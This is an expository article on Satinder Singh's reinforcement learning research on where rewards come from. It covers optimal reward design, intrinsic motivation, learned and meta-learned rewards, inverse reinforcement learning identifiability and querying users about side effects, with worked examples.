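# Satinder Singh on where rewards come from and reward-driven intelligence

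## Singh's work and the meaning of reward

Satinder Singh is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind. He works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Most researchers treat the reward as part of the task, such as points in a game or a bonus for reaching the end of a maze. Singh has spent much of his career studying where the reward should come from and how much a machine can achieve by maximising it.

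Four lines of Singh's work concern the meaning of reward. With his doctoral adviser Andrew Barto, the psychologist Richard Lewis and others, he asked which reward a designer should build into an agent, and found cases where the best choice differs from the designer's own objective. With Kareem Amin and Nan Jiang, he studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone it assumes is maximising it. With Shun Zhang and Edmund Durfee, he worked out which questions a machine should ask its user before changing things the user never mentioned. In 2021 he joined David Silver, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton in proposing that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. This work is a small part of his output. The University of Michigan's *Papers in Reverse Chronological Order*, which lists his publications up to 2022, also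 includes papers on seizure detection, double-teaming in basketball and text messages that remind patients to take their blood-pressure drugs.

Singh, whose full name is Satinder Singh Baveja, discussed his background on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL in June 2025. His doctoral supervisor was Barto, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. After Barto's retirement event, some of the guests shared a taxi to the airport and came up with the idea for Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making, a meeting where neuroscientists and psychologists would talk to computer scientists. Singh became one of its founders. His papers on reward also combine these fields, and take much of their vocabulary from the psychology of motivation.

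The episode's description lists his affiliations as Google DeepMind and Michigan, and the University of Michigan's *Satinder Singh Baveja* page lists him as a professor of computer science and engineering. His entry in the bibliographic database dblp, *Satinder Singh 0001*, also lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Colorado Boulder, AT&T Labs and the firm Syntek Capital, without dates. He was the first Toyota Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Michigan, according to the Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota Funds Professorship in AI at U‑Michigan*. Jason Corso now holds that chair.

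Singh's documented involvement in AI safety goes back at least to 2016, when Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. It named Singh among the co-principal investigators and collaborators, and the center's *Our People* page still lists him as faculty. Singh (2017) spoke on *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* at the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The following year, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh described avoiding harmful side effects as an AI safety problem. They thanked the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research for its support and Open Philanthropy for its grant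 to the Berkeley center. Readers looking for Singh's views on AI risk have to rely on papers like this one, which makes no forecast about advanced AI and is about a robot that may dirty a carpet or move a fragile box.

### States, policies and values

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, the probability of reaching each next state from a given state and action, and a reward for taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

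A simple example is a cleaning robot with two states, the dock and the kitchen. In the dock it can rest, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it there, or set off for the kitchen, which earns −1. Setting off gets it to the kitchen with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays in the dock. In the kitchen its only action is to clean, which earns 2 at every step and keeps it there.

So there are two policies to compare: rest for ever, or set off and clean for ever. Both add up to infinity if one simply sums the rewards. The usual remedy is a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. With γ = 0.9, resting for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Being in the kitchen is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The value V of being in the dock and setting off is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of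 wherever the robot ends up:

V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × V)

This gives V ≈ 16.3. Setting off beats resting, 16.3 to 10, and is the optimal policy.

With γ = 0.5, the optimal policy is instead to stay in the dock. Resting is now worth 2, the kitchen is worth 4, and setting off from the dock is worth only about 0.67. The house and the rewards are the same, but the robot gives less weight to later rewards.

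These sums assume that someone knows the probabilities and the rewards in advance. A learning agent usually does not, and has to estimate values from experience. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave their simulated agents a standard method for this, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields a reward r and a next state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

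Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in the next state. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and all the robot's estimates start at 0. Its first step of cleaning raises the estimate for cleaning to 0.2, its second raises it to 0.398, and with enough steps the estimate approaches the true value of 20. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so it occasionally tries a trip that looks wasteful.

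The value of the kitchen then spreads back to the dock. Suppose the estimate for cleaning has reached 10 when the householder carries the robot back to its dock, and the estimate for setting off is still 0. One successful trip raises the estimate for setting off to 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 0.8. The estimate rises even though the trip itself earned −1, because the trip led to a place the robot had learned to value. The estimates an agent builds up this way are its value function, a learned prediction of the total future reward from each state.

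### Three things that people call "the reward"

In the example, the rewards are the numbers 1, −1 and 2, which the robot receives and learns from. Singh, Lewis and Barto point out that the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning work with rewards from any source, as long as the numbers stay within some bound. They see this as a strength, because the same mathematics then covers hunger, curiosity and addiction, but also as a weakness, because it does not specify what makes one reward function better than another.

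The designer's objective is separate from the agent's reward. Suppose the manufacturer judges the robot by how many of its first 100 steps it spends cleaning. Singh and his co-authors call this a fitness function, which takes the agent's whole history and returns a score. A robot that discounts at 0.5 and follows its optimal policy rests for all 100 steps and scores 0. If the manufacturer cuts the reward for resting from 1 to 0, setting off, still worth about 0.67, becomes the better choice, and the robot scores about 99 on average. The manufacturer raised the score by changing a number inside the robot, while its own objective stayed the same. In animals, the corresponding objective is reproductive success, and evolution is the designer.

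Neither the reward nor the manufacturer's score necessarily captures what a person cares about. The householder wants a clean kitchen and also wants the cat to stay indoors. If the robot leaves a door open on its way and the cat escapes, both numbers stay the same. The open door is a side effect, a change that an agent makes to the world while pursuing its goal but that isn't part of the goal. Zhang and colleagues, who use much the same example, explain that users lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything a machine must leave alone. Users may also wrongly assume that it has common sense about cats and vases.

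Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to infer what the person cares about without a list. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine learns behaviour that earns reward under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to work out the reward function from observed behaviour. If the householder walks back across the hall every time to shut the door, the machine looks for rewards that make the detour worthwhile.

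### The critic inside the organism

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and the environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back states and rewards. The rewards come from a "critic", a component that evaluates the agent's behaviour, and the diagram places this critic in the environment.

Singh and colleagues argued in 2009 that this picture is seriously misleading for anyone who wants to compare it with an animal, a point Barto and Sutton had already made in their textbook. An animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. But the dopamine system is separate from the part that learns which action to take, so it belongs to that part's environment. Singh and colleagues therefore divided the environment into an external environment, which is the world beyond the skin, and an internal environment,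 which consists of the systems inside the animal but outside its learning system. The critic is part of the internal environment, so all rewards are internal.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues clarified the term "reward" using a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. Rewards are objects or events that make an animal come back for more, while reward signals are produced by neurons. A piece of fruit is a reward, for example, and the brain's response to eating it is a reward signal. A reward in reinforcement learning is a reward signal in this sense.

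This change moves a line in a diagram and, as the authors say, leaves the mathematics as it was, so one could object that it is minor. The argument also needs some adjustment for machines, since a chess program seems to get its reward from the result of the game, which is out in the world. But checkmate is a position on a board, and a programmer wrote the line of code that turns it into the +1 the program learns from. In machines as in animals, something built the critic and could have built it differently, which makes the choice of a reward function a problem that one can study.

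Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which is doing something for a specific rewarding outcome, from intrinsic motivation, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci describe as "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". If all reward signals arise inside the organism, the two kinds of motivation can't be distinguished by where the signal arises. They also can't be distinguished by where the information behind the signal comes from. Food is a textbook extrinsic reward, but how rewarding it is depends on how full the animal is, which is part of its internal state. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given anything for it. This is a textbook case of intrinsic motivation, but the puzzles were in the monkeys' external environment.

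### Primary and secondary, extrinsic and intrinsic

Psychologists also divide rewards into primary and secondary. Evolution made primary rewards innately rewarding, while secondary rewards become rewarding through learning, because they predict primary ones. In reinforcement learning, the critic's output corresponds to primary reward, and the value function is the basis of secondary reward. For the cleaning robot, the reward of 2 for each step of cleaning is primary. Arriving in the kitchen is a secondary reward because the robot has learned what happens there.

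Curiosity would be secondary in Clark Hull's old and influential drive theory, which traces all behaviour to a few bodily drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Whatever reduces a drive reinforces the behaviour that led to it, and anything that regularly accompanies the reduction becomes reinforcing too. On this account, a child explores because exploring has led to food or comfort before.

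Singh and colleagues explain in the 2010 article why most psychologists gave up this view. Under some conditions hungry rats prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. These findings show that the motive is strong, but it could still be learned. Two other findings are stronger evidence against Hull. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that exploring brings rewards. And a secondary reward loses its effect unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps motivating animals even without this pairing.

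Singh and his co-authors conclude that intrinsic rewards are primary rewards, present from the start of the agent's life. They add that evolution probably made exploration and play pleasant because these helped animals reproduce. This second claim is an inference, because the experiments show that animals do not acquire the motive to explore and play through association with food, but do not show what advantage it gave the animals' ancestors.

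The distinction between primary and secondary rewards is therefore independent of the one between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. The taste of food is a primary extrinsic reward, and getting an unfamiliar box open can be a primary intrinsic reward. Either can give rise to secondary rewards. An animal may come to like the sound of the food bowl, or the corner where new boxes tend to appear. A learning algorithm treats all of these alike because it receives a single unlabeled number at each step.

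The line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is less clear. In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues used the terms but admitted that the difference is hard to make precise. By 2010 they had concluded that no hard and fast computational feature separates the two, and that rewarded behaviours differ by degrees in how directly they serve evolutionary success. Eating serves it directly, while fiddling with a latch serves it much less directly, helping only when there turns out to be food behind the latch.

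## Choosing a reward that differs from the designer's objective

The cleaning robot scored better on its manufacturer's measure once the reward for resting had dropped from 1 to 0. Singh and colleagues turned this kind of adjustment into a search problem in 2009. The problem has four ingredients:

- A, the agent, complete with its learning algorithm and settings
- R, the set of reward functions that the designer could give it
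- P, a probability distribution over the environments it may have to live in
- F, the designer's objective or fitness function, which scores the history h of a whole lifetime

To score a reward function r, the designer draws an environment E from P, lets the agent learn there from r for a lifetime, and computes F(h). The optimal reward function r* has the highest average score over many such lifetimes:

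r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the histories that can arise when agent A learns from r in environment E. Singh and colleagues require R to include the fitness-based reward, which is positive whenever the agent's fitness rises. Because the search could pick that reward, r* can never do worse than it on average. Whether r* does better depends on the agent as well as the task, since A appears in the formula.

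The definition involves two nested searches. The outer search compares reward functions across many environments, so it favours rewards that capture what those environments have in common. In the inner search, the agent learns what is particular to its own environment and stores it in the value function.

### Thirst and boxes

The 2009 paper tested this on a simulated animal in a 6-by-6 grid, which barriers divide into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the two corners vary between environments. Eating relieves the animal's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

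Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each made of four numbers, and let Q-learning agents live for 75,000 steps with each. These were the best four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. There, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, from −0.01 to −0.05, although thirst itself has no effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent rarely ate. The bottom row looks odd because it gives a higher reward for being thirsty, but Singh and his coauthors set those states aside because they occur so seldom.

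A fitness-based reward can also teach an agent to drink, but only after the value of food has spread back, step by step, to the water. The thirst penalty gives the agent feedback as soon as it drinks. The penalty works in every environment because water always helps, and each agent learns its own route to the water.

In the second experiment, two boxes sat in corners of the same grid. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat the food inside during that step. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step, and a closed box has food in it. Fitness is the number of meals. In one condition, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so an agent could not gain any fitness during that half.

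The best of 54,000 reward functions for this condition gave an agent that had just eaten 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if one was. A hungry agent got −0.01 if a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. That 0.04 difference was enough to make the agent open empty boxes, which a psychologist would call play. When food appeared at step 10,000, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

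The best reward also made the agent run back and forth between the boxes, while the fitness-based agents mostly waited beside one for it to close. Running helps because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the trip takes fewer. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to produce this difference, and they let the reward depend on the state of the boxes to allow for play. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for play can be optimal, but not how often it would be in environments that weren't designed for it.

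### Why the objective can be a poor reward

It is surprising that another reward outperforms the fitness-based one, which describes exactly what the designer wants. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited planning, memory and knowledge would do best with the designer's objective as its reward. Real agents are bounded, and a different reward can partly make up for their limits. They conclude that designers should often give agents goals that differ from the designers' own, and that the right difference depends on the agent's particular limit.

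In their first experiment, Sorg and colleagues limited how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent is a bird in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. From some squares the bird has to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird with a shorter horizon sees no difference between its actions there and picks one at random. The researchers added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. This makes neglected actions attractive, so the bird searches the corridors systematically.

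The added reward gave no advantage at either end of the range of planning depths. At depth 0 the bird acted randomly whatever its reward, and at depth 8 or more the objective alone was already optimal. In between, the added reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

Three further experiments let the bird plan as far ahead as it liked but limited what it could see or model. In the first, it could see the worm only when standing on the same square. In the second, it could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm, an effect its model of the world could not represent. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

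| Limit | Random actions | Objective as reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal. For the other two, the reference agent is the best agent that avoids the trouble spot.

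In the hidden worm experiment, the bird whose reward was the designer's objective did about 700 times worse than one acting at random. Its model predicted food wherever it had eaten before, so it got stuck and stopped exploring. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating. In the dark room and fan experiments, the best reward instead penalised the bird for entering places where its model had predicted badly, and the bird learned to take the long way round. The reward tuned for the dark room also worked well with the fan, and vice versa.

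A fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The agent was limited by a coarse approximation of the value function. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the agents given the plain objective used conventional settings, because finding the best settings is usually intractable. Better tuning might have closed some of the gap, but it could hardly have closed a 700-fold deficit against random behaviour.

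Shaping rewards, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, are a safer way to help a slow learner because they speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. Singh and colleagues argue that they are not enough. Adding a shaping reward is equivalent to starting Q-learning from different initial estimates, so its effect fades as the agent learns, but the bird with the hidden worm needs to keep exploring all its life. Preserving the optimal policy also doesn't help if the agent can never reach it.

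Their results also conflict with a rule in Sutton and Barto's textbook that the reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without reaching the goal. But the rewards their search found contained knowledge about how to succeed, and they raised fitness.

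### Paying for the search

The search for such rewards in the Boxes experiment took more than ten million simulated lifetimes, with 200 sampled environments for each of 54,000 reward functions. A search that large is feasible for evolution, but a designer might do better to use the computing time for deeper planning and keep the objective as the reward.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, also from 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced the exhaustive search with a method that improves the reward during a single lifetime. A planning agent uses its reward function to choose actions, so changing the reward function's parameters, θ, changes its policy. The method estimates from experience how the designer's score depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions, then calculates how those probabilities depend on θ, which takes much the same computation as planning. Multiplying the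 two gives the direction in which to adjust θ, and the agent takes a small step that way after each action. They proved that, under certain conditions, θ settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum of the designer's score.

In a version of the corridor world where no worm is more than 6 steps away, agents that planned 6 steps ahead gained nothing from adjusting their rewards, but agents that planned fewer steps ahead improved. When the reward function had a separate number for every combination of observation and action, they approached the best possible score at every planning depth. They did so even with a map that left out the walls, although learning then took more than ten times as long. A reward function this detailed can produce any policy regardless of the agent's model, and without planning the method reduces to an ordinary way of learning a policy directly. So part of this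 success comes from the large number of separate reward values, which would be impractical in a large problem.

The experiments measured learning in steps of experience and left out the computing time. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore separated two claims:

- **Weak mitigation:** some reward function makes the agent score higher on the designer's objective than the objective itself does as a reward. The cost of finding it does not count.
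- **Strong mitigation:** with a fixed budget of computing time per decision, an agent that spends part of it on improving its reward outscores the best agent that spends all of it on pursuing the objective.

They tested strong mitigation with a two-part agent. An actor plans its moves using the current reward function, while a critic keeps adjusting that function to raise the designer's score. In a small foraging world, the two-part agent outperformed planning with the designer's own objective when computing time was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, planning more deeply with the designer's objective worked better. In a larger world with a different planner, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds.

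The experiments also included the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ states on a standard board. The critic learned how much to reward the actor for holding each of the 64 squares. This nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest setting, but the two-part agent still played better than the conventional player given the same total time. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial against the same opponent. The critic could use what it learned in one game in the next, while the conventional player only searched ahead from the current position, so some of the advantage may come from learning in general rather than from learning a reward.

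The objection about cost therefore holds when computing time is plentiful, and fails in these tests when it is scarce.

### Rewards learned by deep networks

These methods worked for agents that plan with a model of the world. Many modern agents have no such model and learn a policy directly, using a neural network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to them. Their agent has one network for the policy, with parameters θ, and another that produces an additional reward, with parameters η. The agent first updates its policy to increase the sum of the task's reward and the additional reward, which gives new parameters θ′. It then updates η to increase the task's reward alone, J, using the chain rule:

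∇J with respect to η = (∇J with respect to θ′) × (∇θ′ with respect to η)

The first factor measures how a change in the policy update would have changed the task score, and the second measures how a change in the additional reward would have changed the policy update.

Agents with a learned reward beat the standard agents on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than ten per cent on 9 of them. This comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because its score for each game is the best from 24 settings, while the standard agent kept its default settings. The results on five simulated robots are more convincing because no settings were tuned for individual tasks. The robots received the task's reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four of them and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

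The additional reward in that work helps one agent with one task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) returns to the original problem of many lifetimes, where each lifetime starts with a new, untrained policy and only the reward function carries over. The reward network takes the agent's whole history as input, so it can reward the same action differently early and late in a lifetime.

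In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new squares until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there. Two hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal. In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began penalising the agent for going to the better object, which made its behaviour less fixed and helped it adapt.

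RL², a method that transfers a whole policy, did better than learned rewards under unchanged conditions because its agents knew how to move around from the first step, while agents given a learned reward still had to learn this. But when the meaning of the movement actions was reversed, the transferred policies did badly, while new agents could still learn from the transferred reward. The reward even worked for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with a different algorithm.

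### Discovering the learning algorithm

If an outer search can improve the reward, it can also improve the rule the agent uses to learn from that reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel, Singh and colleagues learned such a rule from data. They used only toy environments to find it, but report that it also achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

A much larger version appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The project page by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), *disco rl*, lists Singh among its nine authors, all at Google DeepMind. A neural network called the meta-network determines how each agent changes its policy and predictions, replacing an equation like the Q-learning update. Some of these predictions have no preset meaning, so the search can also determine how they are used. Hundreds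 of agents learn in parallel in different environments using the same meta-network, which the system adjusts to improve their performance.

Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it without further adjustment on two other collections of tasks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks and improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. Some of the new predictions anticipated large rewards and how random the agent's future behaviour would be.

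This is strong evidence that an automated outer search can improve on human design at scale, but weaker evidence about rewards in particular, because the agents still receive each environment's own reward and the search changes only how they use it. It also does not show which kind of outer search works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons in this field in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

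### Who supplies the objective?

All of this work takes the designer's objective, F, as given. One could object that this only replaces the question of where rewards come from with the question of where the objective comes from.

In this account, reproductive success plays the role of F for animals, so nobody has to write it down. For machines, Bratman and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that their framework assumes the human's objective is known from the start. The framework separates two jobs that a reward usually does at once, evaluating behaviour and guiding it. F only has to evaluate behaviour, and Singh and colleagues allow it to be any function of an agent's whole lifetime, so the designer can score the final result without working out what feedback would help the agent at each step.

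That makes F easier to supply, but supplying it can still be hard. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a designer may not know how to measure the satisfaction of the people a machine deals with, or how to weigh energy use against speed. A better search doesn't help with this, because even the optimal reward function for the manufacturer's score gives the cleaning robot no reason to keep the cat indoors. For finding out what a person wants, Bratman and colleagues point to inverse reinforcement learning and to preference elicitation, which asks the person questions.

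## Finding out what a person wants: inferred rewards and questions about side effects

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot single out a person's reward function from one task, however closely the machine watches. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything the person does. Even with that ruled out, many other reward functions still fit. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of someone who always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square on that path, y, is also rewarding, but less so.

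### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh trace part of the problem to what they call representational unidentifiability, which means that different numbers can express the same preferences. Suppose four states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A person with either set of rewards would behave identically in every possible environment, so the two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent and a learner needs to find only one of them. Observations also can't rule out the all-zero reward, however many there are, so Amin and Singh require a correct answer only when the person does have preferences.

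The maze is a case of experimental unidentifiability, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour there but different behaviour in other mazes. If the experimenter moves the walls so that the shortest path to x no longer passes y, a detour through y shows that y is rewarding. To compare the two rewards, the experimenter can use a maze in which x is 11 steps away and y only 4.

An experimenter who can design any environment needs few experiments. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. Then, in each remaining state, they let the person choose between staying there and gambling on the best or worst state, and adjust the odds until they find the state's value. With d states and accuracy ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). Real experimenters may only be able to move some walls. For them, Amin and Singh propose always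 picking the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards, and prove that this comes close to the best possible strategy if somewhat more experiments are allowed.

### Seven tasks for one hidden number

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh model a person as acting to maximise the sum of two rewards, θ + R. The person's own reward, θ, stays the same in every task, while R comes from the task and is given to the machine. When someone parks a car, R might reward getting into the space, while θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbours.

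This changes which rewards count as equivalent. Doubling θ while R stays the same gives courtesy more weight relative to parking, so scale now matters. Only adding the same constant to every state's reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and Amin and colleagues rule out even that change by fixing the reward of one reference state at 0.

Their proof that a machine can find θ uses a very simple environment. In every other state the person has two options: stay there for ever, or leave for the reference state and remain there for ever. Staying earns θ + R at each step and leaving earns 0, so the person stays if θ + R is positive. By varying R, the machine can run a binary search. Here is the search for a hidden θ of 0.3, when the machine knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1:

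| Task | R | θ + R | Choice | Remaining range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | −0.0125 | leave | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | −0.28125 | 0.01875 | stay | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | −0.296875 | 0.003125 | stay | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

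The midpoint of the last range is about 0.305, which is off by at most 1/128, or less than 0.01. After six tasks, the error could still have been as large as 1/64. The machine can search every state at the same time, so seven tasks are enough whether there is one state or a thousand.

### When the machine cannot choose the tasks

A household robot can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let an adversary choose them. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε, which counts as a mistake.

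Their algorithm tracks the region where θ could still lie and acts as if θ were at its centre. A mistake shows that θ lies on one side of a line through the centre, so the algorithm discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. The region shrinks with every mistake but always contains the rewards very close to θ, so the mistakes eventually stop. With d reward dimensions, the algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks the adversary sets.

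No algorithm can do better than order d log(1/ε) in the worst case, because the adversary can test one dimension at a time and set R so that the machine has an even chance of being wrong. This explains much of the difference from the binary search, which gives information about all the states at once.

Although the upper bound is reassuring in theory, it is large in practice. For ten dimensions and ε = 0.01, the formula in the proof gives a limit of about 1,570 mistakes. The guarantee also covers only behaviour, so the machine may never learn θ itself. If the adversary keeps repeating one task, the machine can copy the first demonstration without learning anything more, which does no harm unless the task changes.

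### People who do not act optimally

All these proofs assume that the person's demonstrations are optimal. In the binary search, a single mistake can spoil the result. If the person wrongly stays in task 2, the machine discards every value below 0.5, and five more correct choices lead it to about 0.51 instead of 0.3. Repeating each task would help against random mistakes, but not against a consistent bias.

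Some inconsistency in a person's choices helps reveal what they want. A perfectly rational choice shows only which option is better, whereas someone who chooses the better option 60 per cent of the time probably cares less about the difference than someone who chooses it 99 per cent of the time. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume a precise form of this randomness and prove that a machine can then recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Under a similar assumption, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a test for whether a single environment without random transitions is enough.

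Newer work supports the idea that variety matters more than quantity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In its grid-world test, rewards learned from environments chosen to be informative worked perfectly in ten unseen layouts, while rewards learned from the same amount of feedback in randomly chosen environments did not. But the "teacher" that chose the informative environments already knew the true reward, so the test shows how much good examples can help but doesn't address how a machine would find them by itself.

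The harder problem is that the machine needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions, and the model will be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the true and inferred rewards rank all policies the same way. If the machine assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the person's, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. The same holds if it is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. But misjudging how random the person's choices are does no harm in the standard models.

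These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them. The stay-or-leave tasks also avoid the problem with discounting, since the better option is the same for any discount factor. But that depends on full control of the environment, which a machine watching someone at home lacks. Their longer article from the same year, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. It also cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a machine cannot avoid the problem by learning the reward and the model of behaviour together from the same data if it just chooses the simplest combined explanation.

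Two recent papers replace the assumption of perfect behaviour with weaker ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the only assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, a machine can learn which action is best but not the full reward. It can learn more if the person's choices follow a specific random pattern that settles down over time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several imperfect demonstrators and keep only the rewards under which none of them does worse than a stated limit. If the demonstrators are varied enough, this can recover the right set of rewards even when none of them behaves optimally.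 Someone still has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

Demonstrations may also leave something out because the person wasn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a person who attends to some features of a task and neglects others. The robot explains in plain language what it thinks the person wants, and the person can then correct it. Singh's work with Zhang and Durfee goes further and relies on questions alone.

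### Which changes are allowed

Zhang and colleagues described the world in 2018 as a list of features, such as the robot's position, whether a carpet is clean and whether a door is open. The robot sorts them into three groups:

- **Free features**, which it knows it may change
- **Locked features**, which it knows it must not change
- **Unknown features**, about which the user has said nothing

It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Its safely-optimal policy is the best policy that changes only free features.

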